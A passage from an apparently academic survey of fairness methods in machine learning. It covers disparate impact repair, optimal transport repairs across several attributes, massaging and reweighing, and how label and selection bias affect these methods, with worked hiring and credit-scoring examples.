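Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018), three of whom had helped invent the repair, compared it with other fairness methods in *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*. They ran four methods on five data sets, each with ten random splits into training and test data. No method was both fairer and more accurate than the others on every data set. A single method's results also varied a great deal between splits, so a comparison based on one split, like many in this literature, may reflect luck. They recommend reporting results over a moderate number of splits.

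The support vector machine was consistently more accurate when they merged several racial groups into "not white" before the repair than when they kept the groups separate. They suggest that ranks within larger groups preserve more information. Merging affected the impact ratio less than it affected accuracy.

Credit scoring has supplied harsher tests. Moldovan (2022), in *Algorithmic decision making methods for fair credit scoring*, compared 12 methods on German credit and on 21,568 consumer loans from a Romanian bank, with applicants under 25 as the disadvantaged group. The figures for profit assume that the bank gains 34 percent on a repaid loan and loses 90 percent on a defaulted one:

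| Data set | Method | Impact ratio | Balanced accuracy | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer loans | None | 0.184 | 77.6% | 0.321 |
| Consumer loans | Reweighing | 0.818 | 76.4% | 0.319 |
| Consumer loans | Repair | 0.964 | 50.7% | 0.270 |
| German credit | None | 0.590 | 71.2% | 0.157 |
| German credit | Reweighing | 0.756 | 70.4% | 0.160 |
| German credit | Repair | 0.819 | 67.4% | 0.081 |

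On the consumer loans, the repair has the best impact ratio of the three, but the ratio is misleading because the classifier trained on repaired data was almost identical to approving everyone. Only 5.7 percent of these borrowers defaulted, so a bank that approved everyone would have an impact ratio of 1, a balanced accuracy of 50 percent and a profit of 0.943 × 0.34 − 0.057 × 0.9 = 0.269. Reweighing, the simpler method of Kamiran and Calders, met the four-fifths rule with hardly any loss in performance.

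On German credit, Moldovan's repair kept most of the accuracy that Feldman and colleagues had lost, which counts against their suspicion that the loss is inherent in the data. But the ratio rose only to 0.819. Most of the attributes in Moldovan's version of the data were categories turned into yes-or-no columns, and the repair may have left much of the information in these columns intact.

Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann (2021) also studied profit in *Fairness in Credit Scoring*. According to Moldovan, they found that lenders can reduce discrimination at a reasonable cost, but that removing all of it makes lending much less profitable.

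The repair may work better in combination with other methods. In *The more the merrier*, Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2025) write that a full repair greatly compromises prediction. They tested pairs of fairness methods on simulated borrowers. With two protected attributes, where belonging to either disadvantaged group counted, the repair alone reached an accuracy of 66 percent, a classifier trained under a fairness constraint reached 77 percent, and the two together reached 83 percent. The combination also brought the difference in error rates between groups, their measure of fairness, to zero. The gains did not carry over to every pair. On German credit, the repair combined with adversarial debiasing had an accuracy of only 48 percent.

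### Every new applicant needs a repair

If a classifier is trained on repaired scores, the scores of the applicants it evaluates must be repaired too. If the employer with the cut-off of 500 repairs the training data but gives the classifier applicants' original scores, it will hire 69 percent of the women and 2 percent of the men, the same as without the repair.

Repairing a new applicant's score requires knowing their group. A score of 600 becomes 512.5 for a woman and 775 for a man. The protected attribute is therefore needed at decision time, whereas a classifier trained on massaged labels can work without it. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge this only in passing, when they remove the protected attributes from the classifier's inputs and note that the repair still has access to them. The example in Holistic AI's *Source code for holisticai.bias.mitigation.preprocessing.disparate_impact_remover*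 passes each person's group to the repair for both the training and test data. Whether the law permits this use of sex or race is a separate question.

MathWorks, which includes the repair in MATLAB, advises users not to add the protected attribute as a separate predictor afterwards. A classifier given both the repaired score and the sex of each person could reconstruct the original scores and bring back the whole gap.

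Feldman and colleagues point out that the grouping attribute need not be the protected one. The University of Texas admits the top ten percent of every high school class in the state, which effectively ranks students within their school, and the school attended correlates with race. A repair by school would not require knowing anyone's race, but it would guarantee equal selection rates only between schools, so any racial gap within a school would remain.

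A new applicant also needs a rank, which depends on whom the company compares them with. AIF360, a widely used fairness toolkit that began at IBM, calculates the repair separately for each data set, so an applicant's repaired score depends on who else is in the batch. According to its documentation, training and test data undergo the same transformation only if each group's values have the same distribution in both. The toolkit also accepts only two groups, as *BiMi Sheets* (2025) notes, although the original method can handle more.

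De-Diego, Gordaliza and López-Fidalgo (2025), in *A proposal of smooth interpolation to optimal transport for restoring biased data*, extend the repair learned from the training data to values that did not occur in it, so that the repair need not be recalculated whenever new people arrive. The extension preserves the order of values, and they tested it on simulated data and the German credit dataset. Their method still requires each applicant's group, and it assumes that the groups' distributions do not change. If coaching raised men's mean score from 400 to 450, for example, a cut-off of 500 on scores repaired the old way would select 75 percent of the men and 37 percent of the women.

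### Attributes without an order

The repair depends on ranks, so it cannot handle categories that have no natural order, such as occupation or marital status. Feldman and colleagues converted ordered categories into whole numbers and removed the unordered ones. Friedler and colleagues mention a later version of the repair that accepts categories, but they used only numerical inputs in their tests because the classifiers they trained required them.

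Removing these attributes first hides some of the predictive performance lost in achieving the guarantee. On Census Income, the starting figure of 74 percent already excludes occupation, marital status and the family relationship attribute, all of which help to predict income. The fall from 74 to 72 percent measures only the loss from repairing the remaining attributes, and a company that wanted the same guarantee would have to give up the excluded ones as well.

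## Several attributes at once: what separate repairs leave behind

Most records have many attributes, and Feldman and colleagues repair each attribute separately. Their proof that repaired data contain no information about a person's group covers only a single attribute. With two or more, each attribute can have the same distribution in both groups while combinations of attributes still predict a person's group.

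### A repair that changes nothing

Suppose an employer has a verbal and a numerical test score for each applicant. Each score follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in both groups. The two scores have a correlation of +0.8 in the favoured group, where people who do well on one test usually do well on the other, and −0.8 in the disadvantaged group, where people who do well on one usually do badly on the other. Because each score has the same distribution in both groups, repairing each score separately leaves every score unchanged.

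The product of the two scores is positive when both are above average or both are below it. This holds for 79.5 percent of the favoured group (1/2 + arcsin(0.8)/π) and 20.5 percent of the disadvantaged group. Guessing the group from the sign of the product therefore gives a BER of about 0.2, the lowest possible from these scores. A company that selects everyone with a positive product has an impact ratio of 0.205/0.795, or 0.26.

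Nobody would hire by that rule, since it accepts people who are bad at both tests, but an ordinary rule does even worse. An employer who adds the two scores and hires everyone with a total above 1 hires 30 percent of the favoured group and 6 percent of the disadvantaged group, a ratio of 0.19. Totals vary more when the two scores rise and fall together, as they do in the favoured group, so that group has more people at both the top and the bottom. Smaller differences in correlation also matter if the employer is selective. With correlations of 0.6 and 0.2, a cut-off of 2.5 selects 8.1 percent of the favoured group and 5.3 percent of the disadvantaged group, a ratio of 0.66.

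Repairing each attribute is therefore not enough to certify the data, and an auditor has to run the BER test again afterwards. The test detects the problem only if the guesser can combine attributes. Feldman and colleagues tested their repaired data, but all three of their algorithms would do no better than chance here, as a linear guesser did in the example with two yes-or-no questions. An auditor using them would certify the data, and a logistic regression trained to predict job performance could then learn to add up the scores and violate the four-fifths rule. A nearest-neighbour guesser would detect the difference, as would logistic regression with the product of the scores as an extra attribute.

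### Moving whole distributions

The joint solution comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving something from one arrangement to another as efficiently as possible. Gaspard Monge posed the problem in 1781. Here, each person is a point on a chart with one axis for each attribute, and each group is a cloud of points. A transport plan pairs the points of one cloud with the points of the other, and the optimal plan has the smallest average squared distance between paired points.

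If the groups are the same size, the optimal plan matches people one to one. Otherwise it divides a person's weight among several partners. Let γ(i, j) be the weight that the plan assigns to the pair of person i in the disadvantaged group and person j in the favoured group, and let c(i, j) be the squared distance between them. The plan minimises

Σ c(i, j) · γ(i, j)

on the condition that each disadvantaged person's weights add up to 1/n₀ and each favoured person's to 1/n₁. Standard software for linear programming can solve this.

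The repair then moves both members of each pair to a point on the line between them:

common point = (n₀/n) · x₀ + (n₁/n) · x₁

Together these points form the Wasserstein barycentre, a kind of average of the two groups' distributions that minimises the transport cost to them, weighted by group size. With a single attribute, the optimal plan pairs people of equal rank, so the method reduces to the one-attribute repair with a weighted average in place of the median. With several attributes, both groups end up with the same joint distribution, so they can't be distinguished by any combination of attributes. The smaller group moves further. On Census Income, where a third of the people are women, women move about twice as far as men.

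For the two test scores, with groups of equal size, the solution has a simple form. Replace each person's two scores by their average and half their difference. In the favoured group the averages vary three times as much as the half-differences, and in the disadvantaged group it is the other way round. The joint repair multiplies them as follows:

| Group | Average of the scores | Half the difference |
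|---|---|---|
| Favoured | × 2/3 | × 2 |
| Disadvantaged | × 2 | × 2/3 |

The scores are now uncorrelated in both groups, and the employer who hires everyone with a total above 1 hires 21 percent of each group. A favoured applicant who had two scores of 1 now has two scores of 0.67, and a disadvantaged applicant with the same original scores now has two scores of 2.

Unlike the one-attribute repair, the joint repair does not preserve the order within a group. Suppose another favoured applicant has scores of 0.9 and 0.3, which the repair changes to 1.0 and −0.2. This applicant was behind the first applicant on both tests and is now ahead on one of them.

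### What the move costs in accuracy

*Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* extended the repair to several attributes in this way, and its limit on the accuracy lost covers this case too. If the probability of the favourable label changes by at most K for each unit of distance that a record moves, then

accuracy lost ≤ 2√2 · K · √(n₀n₁)/n · W

W is the distance between the two groups, the square root of the optimal plan's average cost. The loss is relative to the best classifier that uses the original attributes and the protected attribute as well. (The last line of the paper's derivation omits a square root, which the formula here restores.)

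In the example, W is about 1.26. If K is 0.1, meaning one unit of distance changes the probability of the favourable label by at most 10 points, the repair lowers accuracy by at most 18 points. If K is 0.25, the limit is 45 points, which is hardly informative because random guessing is right half the time.

The same paper compared joint and separate repairs on a version of Census Income with 29,825 people and five numerical attributes. The classifiers learned from unrepaired records and made predictions for 2,500 repaired ones. One joint repair gives each person a single new record, and the other splits people's records into several weighted ones.

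| Classifier | Repair | Error | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | None | 20.6% | 0.50 |
| Logistic regression | Separate | 21.3% | 0.94 |
| Logistic regression | Joint, single records | 21.8% | 0.94 |
| Logistic regression | Joint, split records | 20.8% | 1.00 |
| Random forest | None | 16.8% | 0.48 |
| Random forest | Separate | 21.5% | 1.09 |
| Random forest | Joint, single records | 22.7% | 1.10 |
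| Random forest | Joint, split records | 20.5% | 1.00 |

Separate repairs did well here, and the joint repair beat them only when it also split the records. Census Income may contain few combinations that reveal sex once each attribute is repaired. But these classifiers could not have learned such combinations, because they were never trained on repaired data. If a company trained its own classifier on the repaired data, that classifier could learn any that exist.

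The paper also compared the two kinds of partial repair in this setting. To bring the confidence interval for logistic regression's impact ratio up to 0.8, a random repair needed a strength of λ = 0.3 and had an error of 20.7 percent, while moving everyone part of the way needed λ = 0.55 and had an error of 21.4 percent. For the random forest, both needed λ = 0.5, and the random repair again had the lower error, 19.3 against 20.8 percent. But at higher strengths, moving everyone part of the way gave the forest the better impact ratio. These figures describe two particular classifiers. Across all classifiers, a random repair at λ = 0.3 guarantees only that the gap is no more than 70 points.

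### Adjusting attributes one after another

Johndrow and Lum (2017), in *An algorithm for removing sensitive information*, noticed that separate repairs do not guarantee independence from the protected attribute, and they solved the problem without a joint transport plan. Their method works through the attributes in a chain:

1. Repair the first attribute as before, using each person's rank within their group.
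2. For the second attribute, rank each person among people of the same group who have the same repaired first attribute. Replace the value with the one at that rank in the whole population.
3. Continue in the same way, comparing people who match on all the attributes already repaired.

In practice few people match exactly, so a regression model estimates each ranking.

In the example, the first score stays the same and the second becomes a measure of how much better or worse a person did than their first score would suggest. A favoured applicant with two scores of 1 did only slightly better than expected on the second test, so their new second score is 0.33. A disadvantaged applicant with the same scores did much better than expected, so theirs is 3. The two scores are then independent of each other and of the group. The average squared distance that people move is 0.8, twice as much as with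 the barycentre. The result also depends on the order the user chooses for the attributes.

The chain can handle yes-or-no attributes and counts, because it ranks people with tied values at random within the range of ranks they share. It can also protect several attributes at once, or a continuous one such as parents' income. To limit the effect of chance on any one person, Johndrow and Lum made 50 randomly repaired versions of their data and averaged the predictions.

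They first tested the method on 10,000 simulated people with two attributes whose relationship differed between the groups. Repairing each attribute separately narrowed the gap between the groups' predictions, but one group still received far more very high predictions. The chain made the two groups' distributions of predictions almost identical.

They then applied it to criminal records from Broward County, Florida, which the news organisation ProPublica had collected. The model predicted re-arrest within two years from age, sex and four counts of earlier offences, with race as the protected attribute. Accuracy hardly changed. The chance that the model gave a higher risk to a person who was later re-arrested than to one who was not fell from 0.72 to 0.71, compared with 0.70 for COMPAS, the commercial tool then in use. But among people who were not re-arrested, the share for whom the model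 had wrongly predicted re-arrest fell from 24 to 18 percent for Black defendants and rose from 13 to 22 percent for white defendants.

The guarantee holds only if every regression in the chain is right. If a model leaves out an interaction between race and two other attributes, some information about race remains. Johndrow and Lum warn against automating this step, and checked their own repaired data by testing for links between pairs of attributes. That check would reveal a link between race and any one attribute, but it could miss a combination like the one in the two-score example, where neither score on its own is related to the group.

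### People outside the sample

A transport plan pairs particular people, so it doesn't cover an applicant who arrives later. With one attribute, a new applicant's value falls between two known values and takes a rank between theirs, but several attributes together have no such order.

De-Diego and colleagues extend the repair to newcomers using cyclical monotonicity, a property that takes the place of order when there are several attributes. It means that no group of people in an optimal plan could lower the total transport cost by exchanging destinations in a circle. With one attribute, it simply means that higher values stay higher. The method first extends the plan to almost every possible record while keeping this property, using a rule that sends all records in a region to the same destination. It then smooths the rule so that nearly identical applicants are not sent to distant places.

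The extension also helps when testing a classifier on held-out data. The developer can learn the repair from the training records alone and apply it to the test records, just as it will later be applied to real applicants' records.

### Small groups and missing group labels

A repair also needs enough people in each group to estimate that group's distribution, and protecting several characteristics together makes the groups smaller. Feldman and colleagues repaired Census Income by sex, by race and by the four combinations of the two. Repairing by combination reduced usefulness about as much as whichever single repair caused the larger loss, not by the sum of the two losses. They attribute this partly to the size of the data set. Their impact ratio for the combinations is an average over three disadvantaged groups, so it can hide a low ratio for one of them. For example, ratios of 1, 1 and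 0.6 would average 0.87 and appear to satisfy the four-fifths rule.

Langbridge, Quinn and Shorten (2024), in *Overcoming Representation Bias in Fairness-Aware Data Repair Using Optimal Transport*, collect records for each group separately until a new record barely changes the estimate of that group's distribution. This gives rare groups enough data for a stable estimate, even when a random sample would include few of their members. In simulations, the repair worked about as well when one category made up 2.5 percent of the population as when it made up half.

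Like local massaging, their repair works separately within each level of a legitimate attribute, such as education. It learns a plan from the small research sample and can then repair a much larger archive. It first assigns each new record to one of the two nearest values in the sample, with the closer one more likely. It then draws a partner for the record at random from the plan and moves the record to the midpoint. The earlier *Optimal Transport for Fairness* (2024) also used a repair learned from a small sample, but that repair performed poorly for groups that were rare in the sample.

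On Census Income, with sex as the protected attribute, Langbridge and colleagues measured how much of the original difference between men's and women's distributions remained:

| Attribute | Standard repair, sample | New method, sample | New method, unseen records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.3% | 0.4% | 13.7% |
| Capital gain | 22% | 14% | 21% |
| Capital loss | 311% | 56% | 30% |

The standard repair made capital loss three times as revealing, presumably because most people share the same value, zero. The new method avoided this, but between 14 and 30 percent of the difference remained in records outside the sample. An auditor should test the repaired archive itself, because much less of the difference can remain in the sample. The experiments also repaired one attribute at a time, so they don't show whether the method removes differences in combinations of attributes.

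Every record in the archive must still state the person's group, and many real archives lack this information. *Group-blind optimal transport to group parity and its constrained variants* (2023) describes a repair that does not need each person's group, although it allows only one protected attribute with two values. Such a repair has to treat a man and a woman with the same record alike. It therefore cannot move the two groups towards each other, as the barycentre repair does, and can make them harder to tell apart only by blurring differences between records.

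### Many attributes

Transport plans grow quickly with the number of people. The full Census Income data has about 529 million possible pairs of a woman and a man. Adding attributes also spreads people further apart, so a plan computed from a sample is a less reliable guide to the population. A sufficiently detailed comparison would show differences even between two samples from the same population, and a plan that matches the sample exactly partly fits this noise.

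Montesuma, Bendou and Gartrell (2025) address the first difficulty in *Wasserstein Gradient Flows for Scalable and Regularized Barycenter Computation*. Their method starts from random points and moves them towards the barycentre, using a small random batch of the data at each step. It was 2 to 50 times as fast as methods that use all the data at once. They tested it on domain adaptation (making a model trained on data from one source work on data from another), so the accuracy figures do not apply to repair, though the speed is relevant.

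Montesuma (2026), in *Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters Through Flow Matching*, trains one neural network, BaryFM, to move each group to any weighted average of the groups. Fairness is one of its four test applications, though its main result is again in domain adaptation, where it had the best average rank among 15 methods on ten benchmarks. Someone repairing data could use it to compare targets without solving a new problem for each. Weighting by group size makes the smaller group move further, while equal weights, which Langbridge and colleagues use, make both groups move the same distance. Like the regressions in Johndrow and Lum's chain, the network is only approximate, so the two repaired groups may still differ slightly. Checking by how much requires a model that tries to guess the group from several attributes together.

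## What biased labels do to massaging and repair

Someone who changes training data to equalise selection rates may have one of two aims. A company that must satisfy the four-fifths rule wants a classifier that keeps the gap within a limit and otherwise agrees with the records. Someone who thinks the records are wrong wants a classifier that predicts the fair labels Y*, the decisions an unbiased process would have made. Kamiran and Calders mix the two aims, because they measure accuracy against the recorded labels but also write that historical labels only partly represent what the classifier should learn.

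In *How to be fair?*, Favier, Calders and colleagues (2023) distinguish two frameworks. In the legal constraint framework, a classifier must satisfy a fairness constraint, which usually lowers its accuracy. In the fair world framework, fair labels exist, but nobody can observe them because a biased process has turned them into the data we have. A method succeeds if its classifier is accurate in the fair world, where fairness and accuracy do not conflict.

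### The fair world framework

The framework requires an assumption about what the fair world looks like. Favier and colleagues consider two:

- **Equal rates overall:** the same share of each group has the favourable fair label, although the groups' attributes may differ.
- **Equal rates for equal attributes:** men and women with the same attributes X have the same chance of the favourable fair label. One group may still have a higher rate because its attributes differ. Favier and colleagues call this worldview "We're All Equal".

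Between these lie versions that count only some attributes as legitimate, such as the choice of university programme in local massaging.

Label bias gives some people the wrong label, and selection bias keeps some people's records out of the data. For both, Favier and colleagues' framework also requires assuming that the chance of a person being affected depends only on their group and fair label.

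Their example of selection bias is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax administration used a model to choose which parents to audit and falsely accused thousands of fraud. The model's data relied heavily on tips from citizens. If people reported foreigners more readily than Dutch parents who had done the same thing, many fraudulent Dutch parents were missing from the data.

Label bias does not change anyone's attributes, so a classifier selects the same share of women in the biased data as in the fair world. If the fair world has equal rates overall, the fair classifier has no gap in selection rates in the biased data either, so a requirement of equal selection rates does not rule it out.

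Selection bias is different because it changes who appears in the data. Suppose there are 100 men and 100 women, and half of each group have a degree. In both groups, 80 percent of the graduates and 20 percent of the others are qualified, so the fair rule is to accept graduates. Now suppose half of the qualified women never apply. The data then contain 30 women with degrees and 45 without. The fair rule selects 50 percent of the men but only 40 percent of these women, a gap of 10 points. To close the gap, a classifier would have to accept one in six women without a degree. In the full population, it would then select 58 percent of women and 50 percent of men.

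Favier and colleagues prove that if selection bias has hurt only one group, the average fair probability in such data must differ between the groups, unless the attributes carry no information about the label. In the example, the average is 50 percent for men and 44 percent for women.

Reweighing works better. They show that its weights have exactly the form needed to undo selection bias, provided the overall share of favourable labels is the same in the data and the fair world. Here the share has dropped from 50 to 43 percent, so that condition fails. The weights still put the chance that a graduate of either sex is qualified at 75 percent, close to the true 80. A classifier that uses them accepts the right people, so its 10-point gap in the biased data is correct.

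### What the data can reveal about the bias

Each combination of worldview and bias limits what the recorded data can look like. Favier and colleagues illustrate this with a toy data set in which the label could be a hiring decision:

| Highest degree | Men hired | Women hired |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 |
| Master's | 24 of 32 | 4 of 8 |
| Doctorate | 21 of 21 | 6 of 9 |

At every level of education, the women's hiring rate is two-thirds of the men's. This fits label bias if men and women with the same attributes are qualified at the same rate and the employer rejected a third of the qualified women. It does not fit label bias if men and women are qualified at the same rate overall. Every man with a doctorate got a job and no man with only a bachelor's degree did, so the employer cannot have mislabelled men at random, and the men's fair rate is 45 out of 63, or 71 percent.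 Two-thirds of the women with doctorates got a job, so the employer can have rejected at most a third of the qualified women, and the women's fair rate is at most 41 percent.

The calculation treats the observed shares as exact, but nine women are too few to justify that. Favier and Calders point out in the follow-up, *How to be Fair?*, that three of the four combinations do leave such traces in principle. The exception is selection bias in a world with equal rates overall, which could have produced any data set.

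Even when the data fit a combination, they don't determine how much bias there was. Suppose an employer hired 50 percent of the men and 30 percent of the women. Perhaps both rates should have been 50 percent and the employer turned away qualified women, or perhaps both should have been 30 percent and the employer hired unqualified men. Choosing between these explanations requires information from outside the data.

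### Massaging keeps the number of wrong labels the same

Massaging keeps the total number of favourable labels fixed. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and half of each group are qualified. The employer hires every qualified man but rejects 20 of the 50 qualified women, along with all the unqualified applicants. The discrimination score is 20 points, so M is 10. Even with a perfect ranker, which puts the wrongly rejected women at the top of the promotion list, massaging corrects the labels of only 10 of them. It must also demote 10 men, all of them qualified, because only qualified men have favourable labels.

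| Labels | Men with favourable label | Women with favourable label | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Recorded | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Massaged | 40 | 40 | 20 |

The discrimination score has fallen to zero, but the number of wrong labels is still 20. The errors now fall on 10 men and 10 women instead of 20 women.

Massaging leaves the same number of wrong labels whatever the group sizes. If the employer has wrongly rejected m women and nobody else's label is wrong, M is m · n₁/n. Massaging corrects M women's labels and falsifies M men's, so m labels are still wrong. With 100 women, 20 of them wrongly rejected, and 900 men, 450 of them qualified, it would correct 18 women's labels and demote 18 qualified men. Women would gain a great deal and the average man would lose little, but 20 labels would still be wrong, 2 of them women's and 18 men's.

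The result is much better if jobs were scarce and the bias only affected who got them. Suppose the employer had 100 jobs and gave 10 of them to unqualified men instead of qualified women. The recorded rates are 60 and 40 percent, M is again 10, and massaging with a perfect ranker corrects all 20 wrong labels. Massaging therefore suits bias in which every wrongly rejected woman is matched by a wrongly accepted man.

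A classifier trained on wrong labels doesn't always repeat them. If the records show only whether someone is qualified, 80 percent of the qualified people in the massaged data have the favourable label, so a classifier will accept every qualified person, which is the fair decision. But if the records contain a detailed score, the ranker demotes the 10 qualified men with the lowest scores, and a flexible classifier can learn to reject men like them.

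A real ranker also has to learn from the biased labels. If the employer rejected qualified women at random, the order of the list changes little, because the bias lowers every woman's probability by the same proportion. But the ranker still gives the same score to a wrongly rejected woman and an unqualified one with the same record. Suppose 80 percent of the women with a certain record are qualified, and the employer rejected 40 percent of the qualified women and all of the unqualified ones. Then 62 percent of the rejected women are qualified, so more than a third of promotions from this group would be mistakes.

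If the employer was biased mainly in some jobs, massaging corrects women's labels in the wrong order. For example, if the employer rejected nearly all women who applied for board positions, a ranker that can combine sex and job type gives them very low scores. Massaging then relabels a borderline female applicant for a healthcare job before an outstanding one for the board. The women whose labels are most often wrong are therefore the last to have them corrected.

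### Repair can leave a classifier that accepts nobody

Repair keeps every label, so the classifier still learns from the employer's wrong decisions. Suppose there are 100 men and 300 women, and the top half of each group by test score are qualified. The employer hired all 50 qualified men but rejected 70 percent of the 150 qualified women, so only 45 of them have the favourable label.

After a full repair, a man and a woman of equal rank have the same score, so a classifier without the sex column must treat them alike. The 200 people in the top half of the repaired scores are all qualified, but only 50 + 45 = 95 of them (47.5 percent) have the favourable label. Most classifiers predict the more common label, so they would reject the top half. They would also reject the bottom half, where nobody has the favourable label. Because such a classifier accepts nobody, its discrimination score is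 zero. The repaired data also pass the test for disparate impact.

If the employer had rejected only 20 percent of the qualified women, 170 of the top 200 people, or 85 percent, would have the favourable label. The classifier would then accept all the qualified people and no others, even though 30 of its training labels were wrong. The result changes when the employer rejects two-thirds of the qualified women, because the labels in the top half are then evenly split.

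Repair helps here because the men's correct labels affect the decisions about women. Without it, a classifier that knows everyone's sex would accept no women if the employer had rejected more than half of the qualified ones. With 70 percent rejected, it would accept all 50 qualified men and none of the 150 qualified women.

The failure at 70 percent comes from the cut-off, and the ranking is still correct. Qualified people have a 47.5 percent chance of a favourable label and the others have none, so an employer who wanted the best 200 applicants would find them. But the employer would need some other source to know that 200 was the right number.

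### When a fairness requirement recovers the fair decisions

*Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) proves that a fairness requirement can make a classifier more accurate in the fair world. The requirement is equal opportunity, meaning the classifier must accept the same share of each group's members who have a favourable label. The training algorithm looks for the classifier that makes the fewest errors on the biased data while meeting this requirement.

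The analysis assumes that both groups have the same overall rate of favourable labels, and that the best possible rule selects the same share of each group. Even in the unbiased data, a fraction δ of people, chosen at random, have a label that differs from the rule's prediction. Bias then removes some of the disadvantaged group's records and turns each remaining favourable label in that group unfavourable with probability ν. Because these changes are also random, the rule accepts the same share of people with favourable labels in that group as before, so it still satisfies equal opportunity in the biased data.

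It must also have fewer errors there than any other classifier that satisfies the requirement, and its main rival is one that rejects everybody. If no records go missing and the disadvantaged group makes up a share s of the data, their conditions reduce to

ν < (1 − 2δ) / (2s · (1 − δ))

In the repair example, s is 0.75 and δ is zero, so the limit is two-thirds, the same as for the repair. The limits match because both methods tie the decisions about women to those about men, whose labels are correct. With δ = 0.1, the limit falls to 59 percent. If the disadvantaged group is at most a third of the data and δ is below a quarter, the fair rule does better no matter how many labels the bias has changed.

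Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, show that Blum and Stangl's conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. They also derive an exact condition under which requiring equal selection rates works, although Blum and Stangl had dismissed that requirement as inadequate. When wrong labels are the only bias, this condition reduces to the same limit on ν.

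Blum and Stangl's objection still holds when records are missing. Suppose half the people in each group are qualified, and half of the qualified women are missing from the data. The fair rule then selects 50 percent of the men in the data and 33 percent of the women. Sharma and Deshpande's condition would permit recovery even here, but only if one compares selection rates in the original population.

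These results fit the massaging example, where ν is 0.4 and the two groups are the same size. This is well within the limit, so an algorithm required to equalise selection rates would accept all 100 qualified people. It can do this because it is free to change the overall acceptance rate, which massaging keeps at the recorded 40 percent.

Two kinds of bias can also offset each other, so that both groups have the same rate of favourable labels. In an example from Blum and Stangl, a quarter of the people in each group are qualified, so 100 out of 400 women are. Two-thirds of the unqualified women are missing from the data, and the employer rejected half of the qualified ones. That leaves 200 women, 50 of whom have the favourable label, so the women's rate is 25 percent, the same as the men's. Massaging would change nothing, and reweighing would give everyone a weight of 1. Yet half of the qualified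 women have the wrong label, and a classifier that treats women separately is equally accurate on these labels whether it accepts or rejects the qualified women. Equal opportunity still leads to the fair rule of accepting everyone who is qualified, because that rule accepts all the men and women with a favourable label.

All of this assumes a single round of bias. Sharma and Deshpande also let the bias act repeatedly, as it may when data pass through several stages or change over time. In the repair example, a 20 percent loss of women's favourable labels did no harm. After five such rounds, women would have lost 67.2 percent of their favourable labels, just over the limit.

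### Correcting labels with weights

Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, start from a different picture of the person who assigns the labels. This person tries to be accurate but is biased, so the recorded labels are the closest ones to the fair labels that still contain a given amount of bias. They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It follows that the bias multiplies the odds of a favourable label by the same factor for every woman. This is a different pattern from turning a fixed share of favourable labels into unfavourable ones:

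| Fair probability | Recorded, if bias cuts the odds to a third | Recorded, if bias changes a third of favourable labels |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 66% |
| 75% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 25% | 33% |
| 10% | 4% | 7% |

In the middle column, an outstanding woman is almost sure of a favourable label despite the bias, and borderline women lose the most. Counting each woman's favourable label three times as much as an unfavourable one undoes the bias exactly, returning her odds to their fair value. Jiang and Nachum prove that training on the weighted data is equivalent to training on the fair labels, except that some kinds of people count slightly more than others.

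Jiang and Nachum find the weights by training a classifier, measuring the gap in its predictions, adjusting the weights and training again until the gap is gone. Kamiran and Calders' reweighing instead calculates its weights once from the labels. Jiang and Nachum prefer weights to altered labels partly because altered labels might legally count as falsified data.

The same weights would go too far if the bias followed the pattern in the last column. A classifier would then accept women whose fair probability was as low as 37.5 percent. Either pattern could produce a gap of any size, so nobody can tell from the gap which one applies. Anyone using the method must also know the fair rates. In a test on images of handwritten digits, Jiang and Nachum relabelled a fifth of the training images as 2s, then gave the algorithm a tenth as the correct share of 2s.

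### Bias against a trait

The recovery theorems assume that no attribute other than the group affects the bias. Favier and Calders concede that this is unrealistic. An employer may reject applicants with foreign-sounding names more often than applicants from the same country with common names, and police who heavily patrol Black neighbourhoods collect more data on residents than on Black people elsewhere. Favier and Calders suggest that future work could let other attributes influence the bias up to a fixed limit.

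Suppose an employer dislikes career gaps, which have no bearing on how well people do the job. The applicants are 100 men and 100 women, and half of each group is qualified. Among both the qualified and the unqualified, 40 percent of the women and 20 percent of the men have a career gap. The employer hires every qualified person without a gap and nobody else, so 30 women and 40 men get jobs, and 30 qualified people do not.

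M is 5, so massaging promotes at best five of the 20 wrongly rejected women, and it demotes five qualified men. That again leaves 30 wrong labels. The ranker is unlikely to do even this well, because it learns from records in which nobody with a career gap got a job. Massaging can't help the 10 qualified men with a gap, because it never promotes men.

Repair has to make career gaps equally common in both groups. It can do so by deleting some gaps from women's records at random and adding some to men's, until 30 percent of each group have one. The labels still show that people with a gap rarely got a job, so the classifier learns to reject them. It accepts 35 of the 50 qualified people in each group. The selection rates are equal, but the classifier rejects 30 qualified people, as many as the employer did. Five of the men it rejects have a gap on record only because the repair added it.

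Deleting the column would have worked better. Because 70 of the 100 qualified people got a job, a classifier trained without the column would accept all 100. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) explains that although an extra attribute can only help an ideal classifier when labels are accurate, with biased labels it may help mainly to predict the bias, and so make predictions of the fair label worse.

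### Removing group information, or choosing what to keep

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, apply this idea to university admissions. They took 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, each scored by admissions officers on a scale of 4 to 20, and treated those scores as fair. They then added an average of b points to men's scores and subtracted the same from women's, with b ranging from 0 to 2.5, and trained models on the altered scores.

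The inputs were embeddings, long lists of numbers with which a language model represents a text. Gender was not among the inputs, but a model could tell a male from a female applicant's embeddings with near certainty. (Given one of each, it ranked them correctly 99.6 percent of the time.) To measure bias, Isley and colleagues made male and female versions of each application by changing names, pronouns and similar clues, and compared the predictions. They prove that the bias a model takes over from the labels is

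2b · (estimated probability of being male for the male version − the same for the female version)

averaged over all applicants. Here the difference in brackets was 0.91, so the model took over almost all the bias. At the highest b, a policy of admitting the top 20 percent would have admitted practically no women.

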